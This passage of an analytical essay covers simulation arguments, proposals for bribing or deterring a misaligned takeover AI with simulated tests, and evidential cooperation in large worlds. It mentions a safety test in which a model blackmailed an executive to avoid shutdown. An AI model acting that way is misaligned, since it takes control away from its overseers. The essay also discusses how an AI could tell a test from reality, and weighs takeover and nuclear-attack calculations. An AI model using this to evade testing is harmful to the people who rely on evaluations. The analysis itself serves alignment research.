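Tomasik's rough estimates are T = 10<sup>4</sup>, D = 10<sup>−3</sup> and F = 10<sup>−6</sup>, and he suggests that E/N may be less than 10<sup>−30</sup>. If E/N is exactly 10<sup>−30</sup>, the chance of being real is about 1 in 10<sup>24</sup>, and far-future work is 10 million times as valuable as short-term work. If there were no simulations, far-future work would be 10<sup>31</sup> times as valuable. The table shows how the result changes with the inputs.

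| T | D | F | Far-future work relative to short-term work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 0 | 10<sup>31</sup> |
| 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 10,000,000 |
| 1 | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 10<sup>−2</sup> | 0.1 |

With Tomasik's T and D, the far future has at least a tenfold advantage, because F can't exceed 1. The ranking reverses only if far-future experience is less intense or harder to influence than he assumes. He describes his inputs as guesses, so the result is better evidence that the advantage is far below 10<sup>31</sup> than that it is 10 million.

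The calculation also separates near and distant benefits more sharply than real projects do. Alignment research that prevents a catastrophe in 20 years saves people alive today, even in a simulation, provided the simulation lasts that long. The simulation argument therefore reduces the value of such work less than it reduces the value of, say, trying to shape the ethics of civilisations a million years from now.

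One objection is that some simulations may last for billions of years. Tomasik replies that a civilisation can't simulate more experience than its computers can support, and will probably use only a fraction of them to run simulations. Most of the far future that we can influence would still be in base reality. He also expects short simulations to outnumber long ones, as short-running programs outnumber long-running ones on today's computers.

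Another objection is that the argument needs near-certainty that simulations exist. Suppose someone has a 1% credence that F is 10<sup>−6</sup> and a 99% credence that it is zero. Tomasik would have her think of herself as all of her copies at once, since they all make the same choice. She then expects 10<sup>22</sup> simulated copies for each real one, and far-future work is about a billion times as valuable as short-term work. A causal decision theorist who thinks of herself as a single person gets the same answer under the self-indication assumption, which makes her almost certain that the simulations exist. Under the self-sampling assumption, she is at least 99% sure that she is real, and the ratio of far-future to short-term value goes back up to about 10<sup>31</sup>.

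## Offering simulated AIs a reward for sparing humanity

An AI that has taken over the world has as much reason as anyone to wonder whether it is in a simulation. If it suspects that humans are running the simulation to see how it behaves, it has a selfish reason to treat people well. Since 2007, several writers have proposed giving future AIs reason to suspect this.

Rolf Nelson posted the earliest well-known version on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. He imagined two futures. In one, people build a friendly AI in 2040. In the other, they accidentally release a rogue AI whose only goal is to work out a certain calculation to 400 decimal places, and which is about to turn the Earth into computers to do it. Nelson proposed making a public promise in 2007 that, if the friendly AI arrived, he would ask it to build a copy of the rogue one, with the same goals and observations, and let the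 copy decide whether to destroy humanity. He would let the copy finish its calculation if it rewrote itself to become friendly, but switch it off before it finished if it chose to destroy humanity. A real rogue AI that had read the promise couldn't tell whether it was the original or the copy. Nelson claimed only a low but nonzero chance of success.

The rogue AI might protect itself by deleting its ability to understand such offers before it hears any. But suppose that sparing the Earth lowers its chance of finishing the calculation from 99% to 98%. An AI that ignores offers finishes only if it is real, so ignoring them improves its chances only if it is more than about 99% sure that it is real.

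Nelson chose a convenient goal for his rogue AI, performing a calculation, because the AI can achieve it inside a simulation. An AI that wants paperclips may not count simulated ones, and if so, it would gain nothing from a longer life in the simulation.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the general method "anthropic capture", in which the AI thinks it might be in a simulation and so tries to do what the simulators would reward. *Message to Any Future AI* addresses the argument directly to AIs, telling them that they are probably in a simulation that has an unknown number of levels and tests whether they are benevolent.

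### Ten planets for leaving people alone

Matolcsi's version, in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, solves the paperclip problem by paying the AI outside the simulation. It has five steps:

1. A civilisation builds an aligned superintelligence and settles a large part of the universe.
2. It spends a small part of its resources on simulating many societies that are about to build advanced AI.
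3. When a misaligned AI takes over one of these societies, the simulators watch what it does. To earn the reward, it must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI, avoid harming people, and rewrite its own code so that it will let humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
4. If the simulators find that this commitment will hold, they reveal themselves and give the AI ten planets in the real universe. It can do what it likes with them, within limits such as not torturing anyone.
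5. If the AI harms people, or starts investigating whether its world is real before it has made the commitment, the simulators stop it. The most it can then expect is a server to run on.

The AI has to commit to sparing humanity early, while it can't yet tell whether it is in a simulation. It is then free to settle the rest of the universe. As it does so, it will become more confident that it is in base reality, since few simulators would bother to simulate so much space, but by then the rule against harming people will already be part of its code.

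Matolcsi would deduct planets from the AI's reward in proportion to the number of people it killed while taking over. He would give it two planets for permanently leaving even a small population alive and free, and up to ten more for improvements to the Earth that its inhabitants don't object to. Nelson threatened to switch the AI off, whereas Matolcsi wants every simulated AI to be better off for having existed. His reasons are partly moral, but he also thinks a clever AI might refuse on principle to give in to threats.

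### When the AI should accept

Let q be the AI's credence that it is in a simulation of this kind, r the reward, and c what it gives up by sparing the Earth if its world is real. By complying, it gains r with probability q and loses c with probability 1 − q. It should therefore comply if

qr > (1 − q)c, which is the same as q > c / (r + c).

If the reward is ten planets and sparing humanity means giving up one, q has to be above 1/11, or about 9%. If the AI expects only half of the simulators to keep their word, the reward is worth five planets on average and q has to be above 1/6.

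The value of q depends on how many civilisations succeed at alignment and how many simulations they run. Suppose that 1% succeed and 99% lose control to a misaligned AI. If each successful civilisation runs ten simulations, there are ten simulated takeovers for every 99 real ones, so q is 10/109, just above the threshold. One simulation per successful civilisation would also be enough if the reward were 100 planets.

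For an AI that calculates in this way, only the total reward matters. Soares concludes that the simulations add nothing, and that the scheme is just another form of the bargain between successful and failed worlds. Matolcsi mostly agrees, and says that despite his title nobody is tricking the AI. He would still run many simulations, because the first AI to take over may not reason so consistently. If it considers only whether it is probably in a simulation, the number of simulations will influence it, and dividing the same reward among more of them takes few extra resources.

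### If sparing people causes delay

Sparing humanity may require the AI to give up far more than one planet, because keeping the Earth habitable could also slow its expansion into space. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach, about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. A reward of ten planets is negligible by comparison. An AI that values all galaxies equally would accept it only if it were practically certain of being in a simulation.

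Matolcsi responds by proposing a larger reward. He thinks it would be easy to raise up to one ten-millionth of a successful civilisation's resources. If everyone alive today received an equal share of the universe, 800 people could provide that amount by giving up their shares.

With a fixed budget, running more simulations doesn't help, because each simulated AI gets less. If a is the share of civilisations that succeed and B is the budget, the AI complies when aB > (1 − a)c, so the offer works if that share is large enough. The table gives the minimum value of a for a budget of one ten-millionth, assuming that successful civilisations and misaligned AIs control regions of equal size.

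| Delay | No rival civilisations | Rivals approaching from 100 million light-years away |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.02% | 2% |
| One year | 0.2% | 23% |
| Ten years | 2% | 75% |

The last column assumes that aliens are also expanding and take whatever the AI is too slow to reach. Matolcsi thinks the nearest aliens must be at least 100 million light-years away, and puts the loss at no more than one part in 100 million a year. But when a sphere's radius shrinks by a small percentage, its volume shrinks by about three times that percentage, so the table uses three parts in 100 million.

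The offer is therefore feasible if the delay is short, but it could fail if the delay is long and rivals are close. The AI's loss may also be smaller than these figures, because it could build its factories on Mars and might want to think for a long time anyway before launching probes it could lose control of.

### If the AI mainly wants to survive

Some AIs might care only about their own survival, or about completing a limited task. An extra planet would mean little to them, so Matolcsi thinks the simulators could ask for much more. The simulators could guarantee survival to an AI that hands power to an aligned successor, which could be built with a duty to protect the old AI. An AI that only spared people would get a 50% chance of survival, and one that didn't cooperate would get at most 25%.

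Suppose that in base reality the AI has a 99% chance of surviving if it keeps power and a 95% chance if it hands power over. Handing over raises its chance of survival by 50 percentage points if it is in a simulation and lowers it by 4 points if it is not. Handing over is therefore worthwhile if q, the probability that the AI is in a simulation, is above 4/54, or about 7%. If sparing people while keeping power lowers its chance of survival in base reality by only 0.1 points, doing so beats not cooperating whenever q is above 0.4%.

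If humans ask the AI to hand over the universe, others can make competing offers. The AI could keep the universe, simulate its own early life many times, and let every copy survive. Other civilisations could also demand its resources in return for its survival. Matolcsi conceded in the comments that this part of his plan would probably fail. The more modest request, to leave people alone on one planet, requires so few resources that it can still work against more competing offers.

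### Could the AI tell that its world is real?

The earlier objections to simulating a planet in full detail don't rule out the scheme. Matolcsi suggests that the successful civilisation could instead set aside real planets, surround them with fake stars, and let life evolve there until it builds an AI. This would be slow, since life on Earth took about 4 billion years to reach that stage, but it requires no unknown physics.

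Soares has listed several signs by which an AI could recognise base reality. It is the first place large enough to explain where the AI and its makers came from. It also has far more computing power than the AI itself, which the AI could test by factoring an enormous number and using the factors throughout its plans, so that false factors would cause errors everywhere. If the AI makes brilliant trades on the stock market, a billion human-level trades follow in response, and these are very hard to fake. He thinks anyone able to falsify all these checks inside the AI's mind would understand that mind well enough to build an aligned AI instead.

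These are good objections to using today's computers to trick an AI. They are much weaker for a civilisation with the resources of many galaxies, which could supply the computing power and the billion traders.

Soares's remaining sign is the simplicity of physics. The program for Minecraft is probably more complicated than the laws of nature, so an AI that found itself in Minecraft could infer that someone had made its world. Our laws are so simple that "this is reality" may be a much simpler explanation than "someone is simulating this". Some of Matolcsi's readers argued that a program that describes our universe and then picks out a simulation inside it seems to need extra instructions. Under a standard way of weighting hypotheses, each additional bit of program length halves the probability, so thirty additional bits would reduce it to about one in a billion.

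Matolcsi replies that an AI on the real Earth also has to specify where it is. Picking out one planet among all those in the universe takes about as many bits as picking out a server on some other planet. If the simulators use the fallback of real planets under fake stars, both descriptions pick out a planet, so the objection seems to fail. It is uncertain whether the objection works against a computer simulation.

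Soares also doubted that the simulators could choose the right civilisations to simulate. He compared them to someone trying to describe the present state of gas that was all in one corner of a box long ago. That person could easily write down a plausible arrangement, but almost no such arrangement would return to the corner if time ran backwards. Similarly, the simulators would mostly invent civilisations that never arise in nature, and the AIs in them might not resemble any real one.

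According to Matolcsi, this doesn't matter as long as the AI can't tell invented civilisations from natural ones either. If half of all civilisations avoid an AI takeover and each of those simulates two takeovers, two thirds of all takeovers are simulated. Details the AI may notice, such as its planet's gravity of 9.8 metres per second squared or its makers' two eyes, don't change these odds, because they are as unexpected in a real world as in a simulated one. Matolcsi and Soares were working out the terms of a bet on this, to be decided by judges, when Soares conceded the point.

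Soares still thinks the simulation is unnecessary. Aliens who wanted to rescue us could openly offer to buy the survivors, or stored copies of their minds, from the AI. Some might do so out of kindness, but others would have alien reasons, so he expects the results to be strange rather than nice.

### Rival simulators

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares accepts that some copies of him are in simulations, but sees no particular reason to think the simulators reward AIs for being nice to humans. The simulators could want anything. For example, an AI that turned its universe into paperclips might simulate young AIs and reward the ones that make paperclips.

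An AI might have a 20% credence in friendly simulators who give ten planets to AIs that spare humans, a 20% credence in hostile simulators who give five planets to AIs that don't, and a 60% credence in base reality, where not sparing humans gains it one planet. The expected value of sparing humans is 0.2 × 10 = 2 planets. The expected value of not sparing them is 0.2 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.6 planets, so the AI spares them. If the hostile simulators also give ten planets, the value of not sparing humans rises to 2.6 planets, and the AI no longer spares them. Friendly simulators therefore need to be more numerous or more generous than hostile ones.

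One of Matolcsi's readers suggested that a victorious AI could defeat the scheme by running huge numbers of crude simulations, so that its younger self would think friendly simulators very unlikely. But if these simulations offer no reward, the young AI's choice makes no difference in them, so it can ignore them when deciding. To influence that choice, the victorious AI would have to offer a reward of its own. Matolcsi thinks humans would offer more, since many people would give up far more than one planet to save the Earth, while an AI that values all planets equally would give up at most one to gain one.

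He also thinks that the descendants of humans are the most obvious candidates, because they have the best reason to simulate Earth as it was just before advanced AI. This is reasonable, but nobody has data on who runs simulations. Another reader pointed out that by the same logic humans should be kind to crows, in case crows built a civilisation elsewhere and are now testing us. Matolcsi answers that no crow ever hoped for such a scheme, whereas some people alive today do and would remember it.

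### Whether the AI would believe the offer

An AI might understand the simulation argument and still ignore it. Matolcsi notes that some people are shrewd at politics but would never take such an argument seriously, and an AI might be like them. An AI that is too easily persuaded is also a problem, because other simulators could convince it to give up everything it owns. Soares adds that if the plan works only on an AI with a particular quirk, someone has to build that quirk in reliably, which he doubts is any easier than building an aligned AI.

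The promise is also hard to make credible. Nobody alive today can force their future self to pay, and by then the danger will have passed. A reader compared Matolcsi's pledge to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi replied that a rich adult probably would honour a childhood vow to spend one part in 100 million that way. After the discussion, he made a weaker promise to support the scheme and help pay for it if he lives to see humanity succeed, unless a serious new objection has turned up by then.

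If alignment is very difficult, the AI may decide that successful civilisations are too rare to be worth considering. Matolcsi suggests making some of the simulated societies less competent than real ones, so that any AI has to consider that better-organised humans may exist outside the simulation. The simulated universes could also be smaller than the real one, to suggest that the simulators have plenty of resources to spare. A third idea, which makes him morally uneasy, is to tamper with the AI's estimate of how likely humans were to succeed.

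### The ethics of creating the test

Ten simulations of a planet like ours would contain about 80 billion people, some of whom would suffer or die when the AI took over. Matolcsi holds that everyone the simulators create should end up glad to have existed. He would prefer the humans to be actors from outside the simulation, or "philosophical zombies", which behave like people but have no experiences. If the AI would notice the difference, the simulators should create real people and give them an afterlife good enough to make up for their suffering.

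The AI can't be an actor, since it is the subject of the test. The simulators can't avoid the problem by making only unconscious AIs, because then any conscious AI would know that its world was real.

Every moral limit the simulators accept gives the AI similar evidence about whether it is in a simulation. Suppose a real AI is constantly miserable and could never become glad that it exists. It can infer that decent simulators wouldn't have created it, so it is probably in base reality and can kill everyone without losing a reward. Matolcsi accepts this gap rather than relax the limit, and he thinks such an AI is unlikely.

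Some AIs may want things that it would be wrong to give them. Matolcsi imagines one that loves hunting foxes. The simulators might offer it 30 planets instead of ten if it agrees to hunt robot foxes that can't suffer. There may be no acceptable deal with some other AIs.

### What the offer leaves unprotected

As in the bargain between branches, the reward is too small to restrain the AI during its takeover. Ord's figures imply that the reachable universe contains about 15 billion galaxies. A nuclear attack that raises the AI's chance of winning control by one percentage point is therefore worth 150 million galaxies to it in base reality. Even if the AI is 99.9% sure it is in a simulation, the attack is worth 150,000 galaxies on average and risks a penalty of only ten planets. Matolcsi thinks such an AI wouldn't attack Papua New Guinea for no reason but might well attack the United States.

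The surviving humans would get little more than the Earth. The AI would keep the rest of the universe and permanently limit what humans could do, if only to stop them from building a rival. For a total utilitarian, this is nearly as bad as extinction, and the scheme is a bad deal for the same reason as the bargain between branches. Matolcsi therefore presents it as a supplement to alignment work, but he thinks it refutes the claim that a misaligned AI would have a more than 80% chance of killing literally everyone. This conclusion is too strong because the argument depends on the AI's decision theory, who runs simulations, and how much the AI minds delay, and nobody can estimate any of these well.

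### Teaching an AI that it lives in a simulation

Two proposals from 2026 would use the simulation hypothesis to encourage good behaviour without anyone having to provide a reward. In *A testable framework for AI alignment*, Habdank (2026) proposes training AIs to accept a worldview he calls Simulation Theology. He compares AIs to psychopaths, who may behave well only while someone is watching. He cites research that links belief in an all-seeing, punishing God with less antisocial behaviour in such people, though he notes exceptions in some groups, and he wants AIs to hold an equivalent belief.

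According to the doctrine, our universe is a training program run by a "Higher-Level Optimizer", much as engineers train robots in virtual worlds before giving them bodies. Each human life is one training run, and its lessons go into a shared model of the human mind that will eventually do useful work in base reality. If an AI killed humans, the simulation would become pointless, and the Optimizer would probably shut it down, which would also kill the AI. Enslaving people or keeping them constantly entertained would also spoil the training, which needs free and varied lives. The AI can't take the place of humans because its mind is incompatible with the shared model. The doctrine also replaces the many-worlds interpretation, which would need unlimited computing power, with a finite set of parallel universes from which the Optimizer deletes the unpromising ones.

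Habdank doesn't claim that any of this is true. His hypothesis is that believing it would make AIs less deceptive, and he proposes to test this in four phases:

- fine-tuning existing models on scenarios based on the doctrine
- searching their internal workings for its concepts
- adding it to the written principles that developers use in training
- including it in a model's training from the start

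He reports no results from any of them. He also concedes that an AI might only pretend to believe, and that a superintelligence might reject the doctrine in favour of a simpler explanation.

The second concession is serious because the doctrine has ten parts, and an AI that gave each part even odds, assuming the previous ones were true, would give the whole a probability of 1 in 1,024. A small chance of destruction can still matter, but the AI would have to weigh it against many other stories about simulators. In Matolcsi's story, for example, the AI is the one being tested and the humans may be actors. A capable AI could also find Habdank's paper and learn that people designed the belief for its effects. Training might preserve the belief anyway, but only by making the AI worse at reasoning about its own situation. Matolcsi's offer has an advantage here, because successful civilisations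 can make it true by giving the promised reward.

*The Simulation Gambit*, a forum post, relies on reasoning instead of training. It argues that anyone able to build a superintelligence would first test it in simulations and delete the versions that misbehaved. A superintelligence would realise this and cooperate with humans in order to survive. With several superintelligences, each would also have to worry that a potential ally was a "honeypot", planted by the simulators to see whether it would join a rebellion. The post gives these payoffs:

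| | The other AI cooperates | The other AI rebels | The other AI is a honeypot |
|---|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 10 | −5 | 10 |
| You rebel | 15 | 0 | −∞ |

Rebelling has the higher payoff in two of the table's three columns, so the post is wrong to call it a dominated strategy, meaning one that is never better than the alternative. The case for cooperating depends entirely on assigning destruction a payoff of minus infinity, which outweighs everything else however unlikely a honeypot is. If destruction is a finite loss of L, cooperating is better only when the probability of a honeypot is above 5 / (15 + L), which is 5% for a loss of 85 and 0.5% for a loss of 985. Even with an infinite loss, the table favours neither choice if there is any chance that some simulators destroy AIs that cooperate, because both rows then contain a minus infinity.

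The post's author used language models to look for holes in the argument, but ran no experiments to test whether it changes how they behave. As evidence that AIs want to survive, the post cites a safety test in which a model threatened to reveal an executive's affair after learning that a fictional company planned to shut it down. The model was in an artificial world run by people who were checking its behaviour. It may not have suspected a test, but the case does not support the idea that AIs behave well because they might be in one.

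*The Simulation Gambit* predicts that by 2027, leading models will flag more than 15% of their own high-stakes outputs as possibly misaligned, compared with about 0% when the post was written, and more capable models will betray each other less often. The author would give up the theory if models became more deceptive and harder to shut down as they improved, without reporting more of their own faults.

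The post also admits that cooperation might not last. If a superintelligence looks for signs of a simulation for centuries and finds none, it may decide that its world is real, which would remove its reason to cooperate. Matolcsi's scheme avoids this by requiring the AI to rewrite its own code before it starts looking.

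## Cooperation with unreachable civilisations

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) means acting partly for the values of distant agents who reason as you do, because this is evidence that they act partly for yours. It needs no reward, promise or simulation, whereas the offer to simulated AIs works only if somebody eventually delivers the reward.

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) argues for cooperating with unreachable civilisations, starting from a game that Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. Twenty people get the same letter and must reply C or D without talking to one another. Replying C gives each of the other 19 players $2, and replying D gives the sender $5. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by replying D. But each player gets $38 if everyone replies C, compared with $5 if everyone replies D.

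If the players think alike, each player's choice is evidence about what the others will choose. Suppose that choosing C raises the probability that each of the others chooses C by d. A player who chooses C gives up $5 and expects 19 × $2 × d = $38d more from the others, so an evidential decision theorist chooses C when d is above 5/38, or about 13%. With 200 players, a d of 1.3% would be enough.

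This reasoning seldom matters on Earth, because we usually have better evidence about other people than our own choices. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker with an excellent record who tells a player that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. She then learns almost nothing more about them from her own choice, so she loses her reason to cooperate. Nobody can give us such a report about civilisations beyond the range of any telescope, so the reasoning could still matter for them.

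Johannes Treutlein, who built the first formal model of ECL in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, sees no sharp line between ECL and acausal trade. He thinks trade in which agents simulate each other is probably feasible only for superhuman AIs, but humans might be able to cooperate on the basis of similarity alone.

### The argument in five premises

1. The world is large. It contains many civilisations that cannot affect one another, and some of their members reason much as we do.
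2. We care about what happens in places we will never reach, and so do some of them.
3. A choice should take account of what it indicates about other agents' choices as well as what it causes.
4. Our choices are correlated with the choices of agents who hold other values.
5. Compromise pays. Agents can sometimes do more for each other's values than they give up of their own, and they know enough about those values to do so.

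If all five are true, we can expect to promote our own values better by giving some weight to theirs.

Only the premise of a large world depends on physics, and it doesn't matter which theory makes the world large.

Cooperation with unreachable civilisations can only benefit people who care about what happens in distant places. Nobody in another galaxy can help a person who only wants to eat ice cream, or one whose ethics consists entirely of rules about their own conduct. Oesterheld thinks most people care about consequences to some extent. In a survey of philosophers, only 23.6% called themselves consequentialists, but 68.2% would divert a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five.

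The premise about decision theory is more contentious. In the same survey, about 30% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as causal decision theory recommends, and about 20% favoured taking one. Nguyen and Aldred (2024), in the FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, respond with cases in which causal decision theory looks worse. In one, a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take at most one. She has put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. She can't have predicted that he would buy both, so a buyer who follows causal decision theory believes that at least one box has at least a 50% chance of containing $3, and he buys it. But the box he chooses contains $3 only 25% of the time, so he loses 25 cents on average. If she offers the day before to cancel the sale for 20 cents, he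 pays to avoid that loss. Some versions of causal decision theory avoid these losses by letting the agent stick to a plan.

In support of the premise about correlation, Oesterheld argues that a decision theory tells agents how to pursue their goals, not which goals to have. Twenty sadists playing Hofstadter's game for hours of torture instead of dollars would have the same reason to cooperate as anyone else. Compromise would be unnecessary if everyone who reasoned well came to share the same values, but he sees no sign of this. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, for example, both reject purely causal reasoning but disagree about ethics.

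The correlation is between the players' reasoning. If a player called Dennis tries to exploit it with the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", the same reasoning would lead a player called Dana to make an exception for Dana, so Dennis should expect everyone to defect.

Oesterheld argues that a large group can contain only limited negative correlation, in response to another concern, that our cooperation could make some agents less likely to cooperate. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing. For n agents who each either cooperate or defect, the average covariance between two of them can be as high as 1/4, but no lower than −1/(4(n − 1)), which is almost zero when n is large.

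### How much correlation is enough

In a hypothetical world with two value systems, suffering reducers want less suffering and art lovers want more art. Each agent can produce either one unit of what its own group values or three units of what the other group values. This is plausible if suffering reducers mostly live in places where little suffering is left, and art lovers in places already full of art.

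A suffering reducer is deciding whether to cooperate. Her choice is weakly correlated with the choices of a billion other suffering reducers and a billion art lovers. If she cooperates, each of the other suffering reducers becomes one percentage point more likely to cooperate, so about 10 million more of them will produce art, which is bad by her values. Whether she should cooperate depends on how many more art lovers will cooperate if she does.

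| Increase in each art lover's probability of cooperating | Gain from art lovers | Loss from other suffering reducers | Net effect on her values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 million | 10 million | +20 million |
| 0.5% | 15 million | 10 million | +5 million |
| 0.33% | 10 million | 10 million | 0 |
| 0.1% | 3 million | 10 million | −7 million |

The unit she gives up herself is too small to show in the table. Cooperating beats acting for herself when her correlation with the art lovers is more than a third of her correlation with her own side. The correlations can all be very weak, provided there are enough agents. If both are 1%, she gains on balance once there are more than 50 other agents on each side. The world therefore has to be large, but it doesn't have to be infinite.

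The break-even ratio also depends on how efficiently the groups can help each other. If each could produce 100 units for the other instead of three, her correlation with the art lovers would only need to be just over one hundredth as strong as her correlation with her own side.

Nguyen and Aldred deny that cooperating in this way means chasing a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. If one agent's choice has an independent 1% chance of changing the decision of each of a billion others, it almost certainly changes between 9.99 and 10.01 million decisions. It would be a long shot if there were a 1% chance that it changed all of them and a 99% chance that it changed none. They think this all-or-nothing case is likely only for someone whose main doubt is whether causal decision theory is right.

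### Near-copies in quantum branches

The agents whose choices match ours most closely are probably near-copies, such as our counterparts in quantum branches that have only just split off. They add little to the case for ECL because they share our values and already do what we would want. A suffering reducer, for example, gains nothing from a deal with a copy of herself. Her correlation with her copies counts against cooperating with agents who have other values, since the copies would probably make the same concessions. If branches count by weight, these copies also do not increase the number of agents.

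Copies can gain from coordinating if they have an unusual kind of goal. For example, someone who wants each theorem to be proved somewhere, but sees no value in a second proof, would want her copies to work on different theorems.

Branches that separated long ago are a better source of partners than recent ones, because the people in them may have different values. The many-worlds interpretation also gives causal decision theorists a limited version of evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). A person who commits today to cooperating causes all her future versions to cooperate, including those in branches that have not yet split. But her commitment does not cause civilisations already separate from ours to cooperate.

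### Treutlein's model of the bargain

With two groups and one cooperative act, it is obvious what cooperating means. Real agents have many options and don't know who else is out there. In Treutlein's model, there are n players in separate universes. Each player has a type, which consists of its values and its situation. It knows its own type and assigns a probability p(t′ | t) to any other player having type t′, given that its own is t. If all players of the same type act alike, the expected utility of type t is

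EU<sub>t</sub> = u<sub>t,t</sub> + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u<sub>t′,t</sub>

where u<sub>t′,t</sub> is the value that a player of type t′ produces by the standards of type t. When n is large, nearly all the value comes from the sum, and what a player achieves in its own universe hardly matters. The formula assumes that the value of each universe can simply be added up. This suits a total utilitarian, but not someone who cares about average wellbeing.

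Treutlein proves that with smooth trade-offs the players waste possible gains unless they all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Oesterheld had suggested choosing the weights by rescaling each utility function so that all have the same variance. Treutlein gives a counterexample in which the first player can give up one unit to benefit the second by three, and the second has nothing useful to offer in return. Adding up the rescaled utilities favours this sacrifice, which leaves the first player worse off than with no compromise, so that player would not take part.

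His preferred alternative is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without a deal. In one of his examples, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Alice's utility is the total they both spend on her values. Bob has diminishing returns in each place, where x units spent on his values give him √(2x). If they act separately, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. Under the Nash solution, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's values and the rest on Alice's, which gives Alice 11.3 and Bob 3.85.

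Treutlein recommends this solution partly because it is simple. Agents who can't communicate need to arrive at the same compromise independently, and maximising the product of gains follows from a few plausible rules, such as wasting nothing and ignoring the units in which each player measures utility. He admits that it may look natural to us because John Nash is famous and published first.

The gains depend heavily on how common the other types are. In his square-root example, players are of two types, and each player divides one unit of resources between the two value systems. The table uses his formula to give the best symmetrical compromise for a large number of players.

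| Probability that another player has the other values | Share each player gives to the other values | Gain over acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

When the probability is already low, halving it reduces the gain to about a quarter of its previous size. The decline is slower with logarithmic utility. Treutlein also shows that a weak correlation with a type has the same effect as that type being rare. If both types are equally common but a player's choice is only a third as strongly correlated with the other type as with its own, the gain falls from 41% to 5.4%.

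Ordinary game theory can't explain why anyone would keep to the compromise. In a Nash equilibrium, each player does the best it can while treating the others' choices as fixed, so everyone acts for themselves. Treutlein instead uses dependency equilibria, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. The players share beliefs about how likely each combination of actions is. These beliefs form a dependency equilibrium if every action with a nonzero probability has at least as high an expected utility, given that the player takes it, as any alternative.

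Suppose that two types of player are equally likely, that a cooperative act produces 2 units for each type, and that a selfish act produces 3 for the player's own type and none for the other. If all players choose alike and there is one other player, the expected total for a player's own type is 4 units from cooperating and 4.5 from acting selfishly. With ten others, it is 22 from cooperating and 18 from acting selfishly, so universal cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. Cooperating can be better even if the two types sometimes choose differently. If players of the same type always act alike, cooperating with ten others is better when it raises the probability that the other type cooperates by more than 60 percentage points.

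Every outcome that is at least as good for all types as acting alone is a dependency equilibrium. The Nash bargaining solution qualifies, but so do many other compromises, and some groups of players might do better by making a separate deal among themselves. The model therefore shows that cooperation can be rational, but not that distant agents will settle on the same terms.

### What ECL would recommend

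In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden expects our descendants to be better placed to use ECL than we are, because they will know more about which value systems exist and will be deciding what to do with whole galaxies. One of his main recommendations is therefore to make sure that future decision-makers, human or AI, understand ECL and don't lose the opportunity to benefit from it early on. An AI could lose it by rushing into commitments to gain a bargaining advantage. It could also lose it by learning too much about other civilisations, since an evidential decision theorist can influence only what it doesn't yet know.

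For people today, the simplest recommendation is to spend less on contests between values. Suppose two factions want different far futures, and each can fund either campaigns against the other or work to prevent a disaster both fear. If one faction moves some money from campaigning to prevention, this is evidence that its opponents do the same on planets where the roles are reversed. Finnveden applies this to people who want to create good futures and people who mainly want to prevent suffering. He guesses that his decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people who don't share his values as about people who do, which would mean giving their values at least 10% as much weight as his own.

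ECL also favours widely held values over unusual ones. Many species may agree that suffering is bad but have very different ideas of a good future. Suppose ten times as many agents share your idea of suffering as share your idea of a good future, but your correlation with them is half as strong. Preventing suffering then becomes five times as valuable relative to creating that future.

Human extinction from causes other than AI becomes slightly less bad, because aliens might settle some of the space we left empty. Finnveden roughly estimates that about a third of the space we could reach first would stay empty without us or another species from Earth, and that the chance of no intelligent species evolving again on Earth is perhaps one in three. Together, these estimates imply that about 10% of the space would remain unused on average. Even someone who valued alien civilisations as much as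 our own would therefore reduce the importance of preventing extinction by at most a factor of ten, and Finnveden expects the true reduction to be less than half.

The recommendations for AI concern what happens if alignment fails. A misaligned AI might meet other civilisations in space or bargain with ones it can never meet. In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden suggests trying to ensure that even a misaligned AI is not spiteful, does not oppose compromise on principle, and does not make rash commitments early on. He estimates that ECL makes such work 1.5 to 10 times as important.

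His calculation starts with f, the value he places on a benefit to a random distant civilisation without ECL, as a fraction of the value of the same benefit to his own. He thinks there is a one-third chance that he will end up with simple values, which a third of evolved civilisations would share, and a two-thirds chance that his values will be complex, in which case he would value benefits to others at 10% of benefits to his own. This gives an f of about 18%. He guesses that his decisions are a third as strongly correlated with civilisations that don't share his values as with those that do. ECL then multiplies the importance of helping distant civilisations by

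1 + ((1 − f) / f) × ⅓ = 2.5

Finnveden calls these numbers "terrible", and the result is sensitive to them. If f were 1%, the multiplier would be 34, and if f were 90%, it would be 1.04. The multiplier also doesn't show how valuable the work was to begin with, or whether anyone can reliably make an AI less spiteful without being able to align it.

He is much less sure that we should also promote the values of distant misaligned AIs, because their minds and decisions probably resemble ours less than those of evolved aliens do. He does not think ECL significantly reduces the value of alignment work.

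Other estimates of ECL's importance are equally rough. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano told Nguyen and Aldred that learning what ECL recommends and whether it is practical might be worth 5–10% as much as learning how to align AI. He later thought some of the guesses behind this figure were too low. Oesterheld estimated that acting on ECL would benefit his values as much as having 1.5 to 5 times his resources.

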